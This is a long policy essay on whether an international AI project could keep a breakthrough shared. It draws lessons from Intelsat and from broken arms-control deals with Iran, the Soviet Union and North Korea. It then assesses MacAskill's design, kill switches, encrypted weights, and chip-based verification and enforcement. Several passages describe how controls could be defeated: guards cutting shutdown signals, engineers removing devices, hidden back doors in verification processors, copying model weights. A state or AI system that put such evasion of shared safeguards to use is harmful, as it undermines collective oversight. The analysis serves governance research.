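The United States then helped end Intelsat's privileged position. American companies applied to compete with it in 1983, and President Reagan allowed them to in 1984. Fibre-optic cables crossed the Atlantic from 1988 and took most of the telephone traffic between rich countries. Intelsat had to cut its prices, and because it had to charge every country the same rates, it cut them for poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less interest in using satellites to win over poor countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

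Intelsat stayed under public control for 37 years, but its ban on regional competitors lasted less than nine. Losing the ban was tolerable for telephone calls, and customers probably gained from it. The Intelsat-style AI project that Forethought has since proposed would depend much more on its ban on frontier training outside the project. If members relaxed that ban when it became inconvenient, the project could continue to exist formally while the most important work happened elsewhere.

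### How good is the comparison?

Hadshar and MacAskill see Intelsat as proof that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that both the leader and its allies can gain. They think weighted votes could leave the United States in charge of an AI project while giving other members real influence, and that interim agreements among a few allies could get it started quickly. They do not claim that such a project would be desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

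The strongest point in favor of Intelsat as a model is that the United States shared the satellite system voluntarily, even though it could have built one alone. A call needs equipment at both ends, so the network became more useful to the United States with every country that joined. In a network of ten countries, the leader can call nine others, and it loses all nine links if it leaves. The United States also needed other governments to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, and the body that allocated frequencies gave each country one vote. An AI developer has less reason to stay in a joint project, because a model that can do research or write software works just as well after its owner leaves.

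Intelsat also handled only the safer part of its technology. The United States kept control of the launch rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. Armed forces built their own classified satellites, and American export rules restricted what Intelsat could learn from them. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had wanted the opposite, with the dangerous work under international control and the safe work in national hands. An AI project would struggle to follow either example, because the same model may help a bank repair its software and an army break into a network.

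| | Atomic control, 1946 | Intelsat, 1964 | AI after a sudden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader needed from others | Restraint, above all | Ground stations, frequencies and users | Chips, and perhaps customers |
| How its lead was expected to change | To shrink, but not for years | To shrink steadily | It might grow |
| What it could do to the others with its lead | Destroy their cities | Very little | Unclear, possibly dominate them |
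| Where the dangerous work would be | In the international agency | In national hands | Hard to separate from the rest |

Other long-lived projects look more like Intelsat than like the atomic plan. CERN's convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. A member that leaves gains no weapon and loses its share in a machine it could hardly afford alone. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983, and neither move alarmed anyone. The International Space Station is a harder test because its partners include the United States and Russia. For almost nine years after the last space shuttle flight in 2011, American astronauts could reach it only on Russian rockets. In 2020 the American company SpaceX began to carry them. This advance made Russia less necessary to the United States, but the partnership continued even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.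 Each country still relied on the other to run the station, and cheaper transport to orbit gave the United States no new way to coerce Russia. Both also kept their military space programmes separate.

### What would have to be true of AI?

Intelsat would be the better guide if the leader still needed its partners after the breakthrough. One promising sign, which Forethought points out, is that the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology to build satellites. Forethought adds that this dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry or already owned enough chips to finish the work, as it might in a short breakout.

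The lead would also have to shrink, or at least matter less after a certain point. So far, followers have stayed within months of the best models. If that continued, an American government might well give up some later control in exchange for more influence over the early decisions. That exchange would no longer make sense if automated research widened the gap every month.

Finally, the members would need a way to share the commercial benefits without giving one another a weapon, or at least not one they would fear much. Forethought suggests that monitoring might keep shared models out of military use, or that AI might help defenders more than attackers. It also thinks sharing would be easier among a small group of close allies. The order that cut America's allies off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 is a discouraging sign, though Washington soon began to relax it.

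On present evidence, a shared project with an ordinary American lead could resemble Intelsat for years. A sudden breakthrough with obvious military uses would bring it closer to the situation the Baruch Plan faced in 1946, though the members would already share contracts, staff and data centres. Intelsat's voting rules never had to restrain a member that could overpower the rest. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether any rules could be enforced against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

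## What do broken weapons agreements show about detection?

Arms control agreements, unlike Intelsat, exist to restrain members that could endanger the others. Inspectors saw Iran exceed its nuclear limits almost immediately, but Western governments took about 17 years to learn the scale of a secret Soviet weapons programme. North Korea left its agreements openly and still built a bomb.

Barnett and Scher's test for sabotage is that detection and response together must take less time than the breakout. The same test applies to any response, from sanctions to restarting a paused programme. Response time runs from discovery until the other members have stopped the breakout or cancelled its advantage. If they are too slow, they can still punish the culprit, but it will already have the weapon or the model, and they may be afraid to confront it. A member that expects to finish before the others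 can stop it also has little reason to fear detection.

### Iran: a deal designed around one year

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The main concern was enrichment, the use of centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for a bomb. Negotiators defined breakout time as how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The American team had instructions to raise breakout time from weeks to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

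A rough calculation shows where the year came from. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 "separative work units", the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges did at most about one unit a year. At that rate, the 9,000 centrifuges Iran was running before the deal would have needed six to seven months, and the 5,060 allowed under the deal would have needed about a year.

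A stock of partly enriched uranium would have given Iran a head start, because getting to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 nuclear deal therefore capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kilograms, far too little for one bomb.

The one-year figure covered only the plants that Iran had declared. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), by the US Congressional Research Service, notes that American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The limits were also due to start expiring in January 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington research group that had seen Iran's long-term plans, estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group, warns that a breakout time below two months could be too short for other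 governments to detect the attempt and respond effectively.

### What inspection achieved and politics undid

| Date | Estimated time to make uranium for one bomb | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2–3 months | No deal yet |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Iran complying, eight months after the United States left |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Iran openly exceeding the limits |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Iran had ended the deal's extra monitoring |
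| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Ordinary inspections continuing |

The first three estimates come from *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), by the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours the deal. The other two are official American estimates that the Congressional Research Service cites.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions while Iran was still complying. A year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits step by step. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in advance, and inspectors checked and reported each step, so there was almost no detection lag. But early warning didn't restore the limits. Iran said it would return to them if it got the promised sanctions relief, but it never got enough to satisfy its demands.

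Inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost daily in early 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By then, even daily visits would have left governments only a few days to stop Iran from making enough uranium for a bomb. They would have had longer to stop Iran from finishing the weapon, since American intelligence thought the whole process would take about nine months, but building a weapon is easier to hide than enriching uranium.

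There is no public evidence that Iran had begun a dash for a bomb. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that in June 2025 the agency had no information pointing to a systematic programme to build nuclear weapons. The agency did find Iran in breach of its obligations that month, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A very short breakout time may therefore provoke an attack even if nobody has detected a breakout.

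The strikes did little to delay an Iranian weapon. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026) reported in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* that American agencies raised their estimate of the time Iran would need to build one to a year, up from nine months. That estimate did not change after the second war, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

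The strikes also left the inspectors without most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Iran barred them from the bombed sites, and they lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

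Iran had also just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Satellites partly make up for inspectors' lack of access. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But vehicles regularly come and go at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran probably keeps the uranium, and satellite images can't show what they carry.

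Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In a June 2026 memorandum, Iran repeated its promise not to build nuclear weapons, but the agreement soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the bombed sites while under threat, and Trump said in November that the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

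Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext for their attacks. The charge is self-serving, but both wars did follow IAEA findings. A member of an AI project that expected inspection reports to help others bomb it would have the same reason Moscow had in 1946 to keep inspectors out.

Both sides contributed to the failure. The United States left a deal that was working, and Iran then chose to enrich uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need. State Department officials thought that even a full return to the old limits would not have restored a breakout time of a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

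### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but its members did not agree to any inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time began a huge expansion of its existing weapons programme. Much of the work went on under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian. In his memoir *Biohazard*, its former deputy head, Alibek, describes more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan and says that the health and agriculture ministries took part. He had a financial incentive to exaggerate, but other insiders have confirmed that the programme was enormous.

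Concealment was easy partly because a laboratory that studies dangerous germs may be doing so to develop vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted the story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

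Their doubts remained unproven until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain during a visit to Paris. He described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992 and added more detail. Governments therefore took seven years to become strongly suspicious and 17 to learn the scale of the breach.

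Defectors from Biopreparat could describe its germs and factories much better than the plans for using them. Even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, according to a paper from the National Defense University, an American military college. An engineer who left a secret AI project might likewise know that it had trained a powerful model but not what the government planned to do with it.

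The lack of inspections may also have encouraged the cheating. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the federation's summary of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, suggests that this strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The United States did end its offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections it could not convincingly prove this.

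In April 1992, two and a half years after Pasechnik defected, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to the programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas still call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", because outsiders don't know what has happened inside three military laboratories. The breach never gave Moscow power over the United States, which had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Members of an AI project might not have that protection if one member's hidden advance could lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

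### North Korea: a member that left

Inspectors in North Korea discovered a problem quickly but could not establish how serious it was. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its declaration of nuclear material, and early in 1993 they demanded access to two more sites. North Korea refused and gave three months' notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). In 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made.

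Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA supervision in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of also having a secret programme to enrich uranium, and said the North had admitted it. North Korea gave conflicting accounts, and analysts still dispute how good the American intelligence was. Inspectors at the frozen plants could not settle the matter, because any centrifuges would have been somewhere else.

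In November 2002 the United States and its partners stopped shipping oil to North Korea. North Korea cut the seals on its nuclear plants between 22 and 24 December and expelled the inspectors on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board "deplored" these actions and demanded cooperation. Four days later North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It was the first state to announce a withdrawal.

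The Bush administration ended the Agreed Framework and refused to hold bilateral talks with North Korea until the North had dealt with American concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Talks among six countries followed. North Korea declared in 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one in October 2006, less than four years after cutting the seals.

Detecting North Korea's breakout sooner would hardly have helped, because the other governments had years of warning but no response they were willing to use. An attack could have started a war that devastated Seoul, which lies within range of North Korean artillery. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

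Stopping the oil punished North Korea for enriching uranium, which was still some way from producing a bomb, but it also helped to end the freeze on plutonium, which North Korea used in its first nuclear test. Members of an AI project could make the same mistake if they responded to a suspected secret laboratory in a way that ended inspections of the known ones. A leader in AI would also have far more ways to resist pressure than North Korea, which was poor and isolated.

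### How AI would change each term

The table measures response time until the breach or dash stopped. Iran appears twice because its breakout time changed so much.

| Case | Detection lag | Breakout time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran under the deal, 2016–18 | Probably days at declared plants | About 12 months for the uranium | Never tested |
| Iran, May 2025 | Probably days at declared plants | Less than a week for the uranium, about nine months for a weapon | Unclear; Israel and the United States attacked without evidence of a dash |
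| Soviet biological weapons | 7 years to strong suspicion, about 17 to learn the scale | Unknown, but less than the lag | About 2.5 years to an order to stop |
| North Korean enrichment | Probably years | Unknown | Others never stopped it |
| North Korean plutonium, 2002–06 | Days at most | Less than four years to a test | Others never stopped it |

Large data centres are hard to hide and slow to build, which would make AI more like Iran's declared plants. If members limited chips as the Iran deal limited centrifuges, a cheat would have to divert chips that inspectors knew about or slowly assemble others in secret. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a similar likeness because both nuclear and AI agreements have to track equipment that also has innocent uses. He thought states would probably tolerate less burdensome checks for AI than for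 nuclear weapons because they cared less about AI's dangers, though that may have changed since.

A new algorithm is more like the Soviet germ research, because the same people can do permitted and forbidden work on the same machines. A better method also shortens the time a member needs to break out of the agreement. Nuclear inspectors can often measure something physical, such as the neutrons that helped them tell Soviet missile types apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can yet reveal what harm an AI system might do. The other members may have to wait for an insider to tell them, though employees of private AI companies can leave much more easily than Pasechnik could.

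Model weights are even harder to track than uranium. Iran's missing uranium is a fixed quantity that has to be somewhere, but a member could copy a model's weights while inspectors watched the original, and nothing would be missing. A member with a hidden copy of the project's best model would start its breakout from that model, and bombing its data centres might not end the breakout.

Growing compute can also shorten breakout time while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. Both keep installing chips, and total compute doubles every six months. This compute overhang is like letting Iran install new centrifuges every month as long as it left them switched off. If the follower cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it cheats after complying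 for a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

Inspectors who could detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario in which the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after restarting. The follower's temporary lead is dangerous only if the follower could use it to do lasting harm.

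Inspection doesn't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. In Gan's example, honest cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and a race after detection 1.0. A 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than honesty, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a government that fears for its survival would want a much higher chance of detection.

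Members may have the most control over response time, since they can decide in advance what to do. Suppose they need three months to detect a breakout and two to stop it. In Gan's scenario, they would have seven months to spare at the start of the pause and about three weeks after two years. If a breakthrough then halved the time the cheat needed, the cheat would finish in under three months, before the others noticed.

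## Can ownership and voting rules keep a breakthrough shared?

Inspectors can only report an advance after a member has made it. A shared project could give every member a legal claim to each advance beforehand, through joint ownership and a vote on how to use it. But running a model takes weights, chips and staff, and one government may control all three regardless of the contract.

### MacAskill's design

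The most detailed plan of this kind is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026 as work in progress. MacAskill doesn't plan to pursue the research further and expects many of its details to be wrong. He tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable, though he is more hesitant in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*. He now gives more weight to the possibility that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI.

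Nine countries would found the organisation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already exchange secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. The industry also depends on Taiwan, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps getting cheaper shares in exchange for chip factories.

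Founders would invest, and governments would vote, in proportion to their shares.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later members and companies, which buy in stages | 23% |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, transferring intellectual property to a company, and amending or enforcing the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States and its eight partners would together have 67%, barely enough. If even one partner withheld its support, the United States would probably need votes from later investors.

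This protection could fail because companies may buy shares but not vote, and the draft treaty leaves unclear whether their shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. It might also be able to do so at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. In MacAskill's summary of the design, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), which prevents this. The draft treaty in his appendix omits that condition, and a real treaty would need it.

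Members would also agree not to compete with the project. They would need its approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and oversight to check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much AI research. The project could lower this threshold as methods improved, but it would have to act quickly after a breakthrough. With the 100,000-fold gain in efficiency that Forethought uses as an illustration, a developer could get the same result from 10²² operations. Agreeing not to compete would also leave the partners without an up-to-date programme of their own to fall back on if the United States shut them out.

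Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and all nine leaders could use the kill switches. Decrypting the model would require six founders to combine their parts of the encryption key. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. The secret key is the height of a degree-five polynomial curve at zero, and each founder receives a different point on the curve. Six points determine such a curve, just as two determine a straight line, so any six founders can reconstruct it and find the key, while five learn nothing about the key.

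Non-members would have reasons to respect the ban. A country would be in good standing if it had neither trained above the threshold without permission nor attacked members. It would then get a share of the profits and cheap but restricted use of the models. It could also trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade. But the free shares are small. The project would divide half of the 10% equally among countries and half by population, so China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get slightly less than 1% of the equity. That is little compensation for giving up independent frontier development, so the other benefits would have to provide most of the incentive.

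### A breakthrough on American soil

Suppose an American contractor finishes training the project's newest model at a data centre in Texas. Tests show that it can automate most AI research. A few days later, the US government sends guards to secure the site and bars foreign staff, saying it has to prevent theft. The table shows how the design would fare during this crisis.

| Step | Rule that applies | Who physically has control | Effect of the 52% vote |
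|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers discover the new ability | A safety policy that needed two-thirds of the votes | The contractor has the weights and the Texas chips | None yet |
| The project considers using the model for its own research | Two-thirds if this counts as deployment, otherwise a simple majority | The contractor | May let the United States decide alone |
| Washington secures the site | American law | The US government has the site; partners have the compute abroad | None; no vote takes place |
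| Partners try the kill switches | Access for all nine leaders | Depends on whether the switches still work | None |
| Partners ask the project to enforce the treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The US government | Lets the United States block enforcement |
| A government tries to decrypt the stored model | Consent of six founders | Each founder has one part | None |

The decision to use the model for research may be the most important, and the United States wouldn't need guards to impose it. MacAskill lists deployment as a major decision but doesn't define the term. If it means only release to customers, the United States could approve research use inside the project with its 52% of the vote, and the model could start work on its successor before the partners had agreed.

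*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a design that would close this gap, but for a project run by the US government alone. Technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of an expert board that a model was safe before anyone used it internally, and again before giving it access to more systems, data or compute. Staff would also report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. A shared project could send these reports to all nine founders at once, so that partners wouldn't depend on Washington for the news. It would also need foreign experts on the board, since a supermajority of Americans would give partners little protection.

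No project rule authorises the order to secure the site, but the contractor would probably obey it, as Anthropic did when Washington told it to block foreign users in June 2026. Partners could call the order a breach of the treaty. However, the two-thirds rule that stops Washington from rewriting the treaty or formally giving the model to an American company would also let Washington block any enforcement with its own votes. The founders could fix this by barring an accused member from voting on its own case, although Baruch's similar demand in 1946 suggests that a great power might refuse.

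Kill switches don't depend on votes. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them. He offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own, so the United States would keep its fraction whatever the others did. Kill switches also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks to keep out hackers, and notes that this rules out a remote shutdown device.

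Guards could also cut the line that carried the signal. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a system that would still work if they did. Participating countries regularly send signed messages to the data centre, which stops when too few arrive. If nine countries took part and the site needed four messages, any six could stop it by not sending theirs. With enough time, the host's engineers might still remove the device.

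Encryption protects the model only while nobody is using it. Chips need the decrypted numbers to do their calculations, so guards who took the site during testing could probably get a usable copy. If the contractor had already encrypted the model and shut it down, Washington would need five partners to open it, but any six of the eight partners could recover it without Washington and run it on the compute outside the United States. The project would have split, but both sides would have the breakthrough.

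That outcome would require the project to send encrypted copies of its models abroad throughout training. If it waited until testing was over, the newest one might exist only in Texas. Even with equal copies, the United States could add its commercial data centres to its half of the project's compute and pull ahead again.

Partners would also have less to offer by then. MacAskill's reasons for the United States to join include shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The partners would already have paid for the training, and the model could do much of the research, so chips would be their main bargaining tool. MacAskill's treaty would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The partners might therefore have to negotiate permanent terms when American power was at its greatest, whereas Intelsat's members negotiated theirs as the American lead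 was shrinking.

### A single laboratory on neutral ground

To avoid a dominant host, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes putting the world's only advanced AI laboratory in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both the United States and China. Member states would require cloud companies to block any outside training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit a thousand times lower than MacAskill's. The laboratory would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones. It would make them more capable only if that succeeded, and would otherwise wait for new evidence.

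The strongest member would find it harder to expropriate the others than under MacAskill's plan, because the weights would be in another country, on machines with no internet connection. It would have to pressure the host, smuggle out a copy or rebuild the system with returning scientists. MAGIC's staff would sign secrecy agreements backed by prison terms and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving, but a government that wanted their knowledge could decline to enforce either commitment. As host, Singapore could seize the building, though it would probably struggle to exploit the model against the wishes of the states that supplied its chips.

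MAGIC has a different weakness because its members might own a breakthrough without being able to see or use it. The laboratory would compartmentalize its scientists' work and vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule and set aside political feasibility. If the Texas scenario happened in Singapore instead, it would be unclear who could order the laboratory to use the model, share it or shut it down. *Taking control* (2023), which adopts the plan, promises democratic oversight, but that would depend on how members chose and removed the laboratory's leaders.

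Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leadership. Keeping copies in several countries would make one seizure less damaging but give thieves more places to try.

### Foreign shareholders in an AI company

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rivals, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The model needs no new international organisation. Bostrom isn't strongly convinced of the idea and offers it partly for comparison. He regards the present system as an imperfect version of it.

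Shared ownership is attractive because property law already exists and investors trust it more than they might trust a new treaty. Rich and influential Americans who owned shares would have reason to oppose a seizure. The company could also keep some data centres and weights abroad, so that a government confiscating its American assets would not get everything. But Bostrom thinks AI companies may be easier to nationalise than defence contractors, because they would employ few people relative to their value and voters might blame them for widespread job losses.

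In the Texas scenario, the US government could leave the shares alone and forbid the company to let foreigners use the model. Bostrom accepts that the host would keep the power to restrict sales. A French pension fund could keep receiving enormous dividends while France had no access to the model. Foreigners might also have little say in the company, because Bostrom's example includes a special class of shares with 1,000 votes each, which the company could reserve for its founders or for citizens of approved countries. His ownership model would probably protect foreign income better than foreign security. The dividends may be enough to keep partners calm about an ordinary lead, but not about one that seemed to threaten their independence.

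### Leaks, monopoly and excluded states

Critics of joint projects say more members mean more leaks. MacAskill agrees that additional countries could make security harder, and Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from all over the world, some with diplomatic protection, could prevent theft. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but admit few people to the most advanced research. This would leave fewer potential spies, but the countries left out of the research would have to trust the ones inside.

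MacAskill's smaller group of founders already has practice sharing secrets, and a monopoly could be easier to guard than several competing companies. But the monopoly's advantage is uncertain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that one project would have fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components, and that it might provoke larger and earlier attacks.

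The second objection is that a monopoly would concentrate power. Forethought tentatively concludes in the same essay that merging Western projects would be bad for this reason. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, warns about a single project that reaches AGI first and gains a decisive strategic advantage. MacAskill replies that several democratic governments would restrain one another, because each would fear losing power to the rest and insist on checks. He also thinks the median leader in such a group is much less likely to want authoritarian rule than a single leader chosen at random.

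This is a good argument for decisions that need six founders, but not for those that the United States could make alone. The project's effect on the balance of power also depends on what it replaces. Even modest foreign checks would spread power more widely than a purely American government project would. But if the alternative is several competing companies, a monopoly would remove rivals that might otherwise match a breakthrough within months. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the leading project would gain more power over the rest of the world if progress were faster, lasted longer and depended less on outsiders.

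The third worry is how excluded states would react. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that China might respond to a merged Western project by speeding up its own work, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause. The essay still finds the overall effect on racing unclear, since a merged project could also be harder to steal from.

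MacAskill would offer outsiders profits, access and an invitation to join. The offer would be most convincing before a breakthrough. Afterwards, the commitment problem would apply to the promise to respect outsiders' sovereignty, because they would have no vote or kill switch to enforce it. If China joined later, it could gain votes by buying shares, but under his plan only founders would hold parts of the encrypted weights.

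### Sharing only safety research

Rivals that would never train a model together might still share ways of making models safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example and examine four risks of similar cooperation on AI. It could:

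- advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- help a rival more than the state that shares;
- reveal other national secrets;
- give a rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a back door in shared software.

The first risk is real because safety and usefulness often improve together. For example, training models on people's judgments of their answers makes them both better behaved and better at their tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues similarly warn that if MAGIC's scientists found a way to get the same performance from a smaller, less opaque model, someone else could apply the method to the largest models and make them far more capable.

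Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure or tests of AI models. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model, and protocols mostly contain knowledge both sides already have. Tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons may involve secret knowledge about them, and shared research software could speed up ordinary AI development.

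Even verification has risks. Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and a country that helped to design the checks could hide a flaw in them that would let it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

A leader could keep its breakthrough and stay in this kind of arrangement, because it would never have promised to share its AI model. Its partners would be no closer to having the new capability, though they might be better able to check how the leader used it. But if shared safety work lowered the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader would have less reason for restraint and might be more willing to race ahead.

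## Can inspection and exposed data centres deter a breakout?

Several proposals try to control AI through its hardware, because a voting rule can't restrain a member that has the chips. Inspectors would count the chips and check how their owners use them, and some designs would build in mechanisms that block forbidden work. The most ambitious plan would also put each side's data centres where its rival could destroy them.

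### Counting chips and checking their work

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could find out how many each had made, follow the shipments, and compare the totals with what each country declared. Unusual electricity use or a tip from an employee might lead them to a hidden site. But inspectors couldn't tell from a count what the chips were doing. A data centre that answers users' questions in the afternoon could train a new model at night, so inspectors would at first need regular physical access.

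Hardware might eventually do part of the inspection. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor. The second processor could issue signed statements about the chip's work, which might let a foreign government check compliance without learning the owner's secrets.

Each government would worry that the other had hidden a back door in this processor. The device could instead have two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differed. A back door would then work only if the blocs colluded.

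Inspectors could also test one finished device in every thousand. If a factory slipped n compromised devices into its output, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 devices, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Sampling would work well against a country preparing a large secret training run, but poorly against theft, because a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a model.

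### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware only reports whether members keep to the agreed limits. A member can break the limits at any time, but the others will know and can retaliate, probably by dropping the limits themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the limits. They might block the training of any model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests, and new rules would take effect only if all the members, or a large majority, had signed them cryptographically.

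For a project that fears a sudden departure, rules enforced through the chips themselves seem better than rules that rely only on reports. If a leader decided to leave after a breakthrough, its existing chips would still be restricted. It would have to manufacture unrestricted ones, which would give its partners time to react. An agreement based only on reports could collapse much faster, because every member would already have computing power that it could immediately switch to forbidden work.

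Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, because a secret way around the controls would do more damage if the chips enforced the rules. Suppose one member frees its chips and the others notice three months later. If the chips only report, the others can drop the limits at once, and the cheat is three months ahead. If the chips enforce the rules, the others stay bound until they can free their own chips. If that takes another nine months, the cheat's lead grows to a year.

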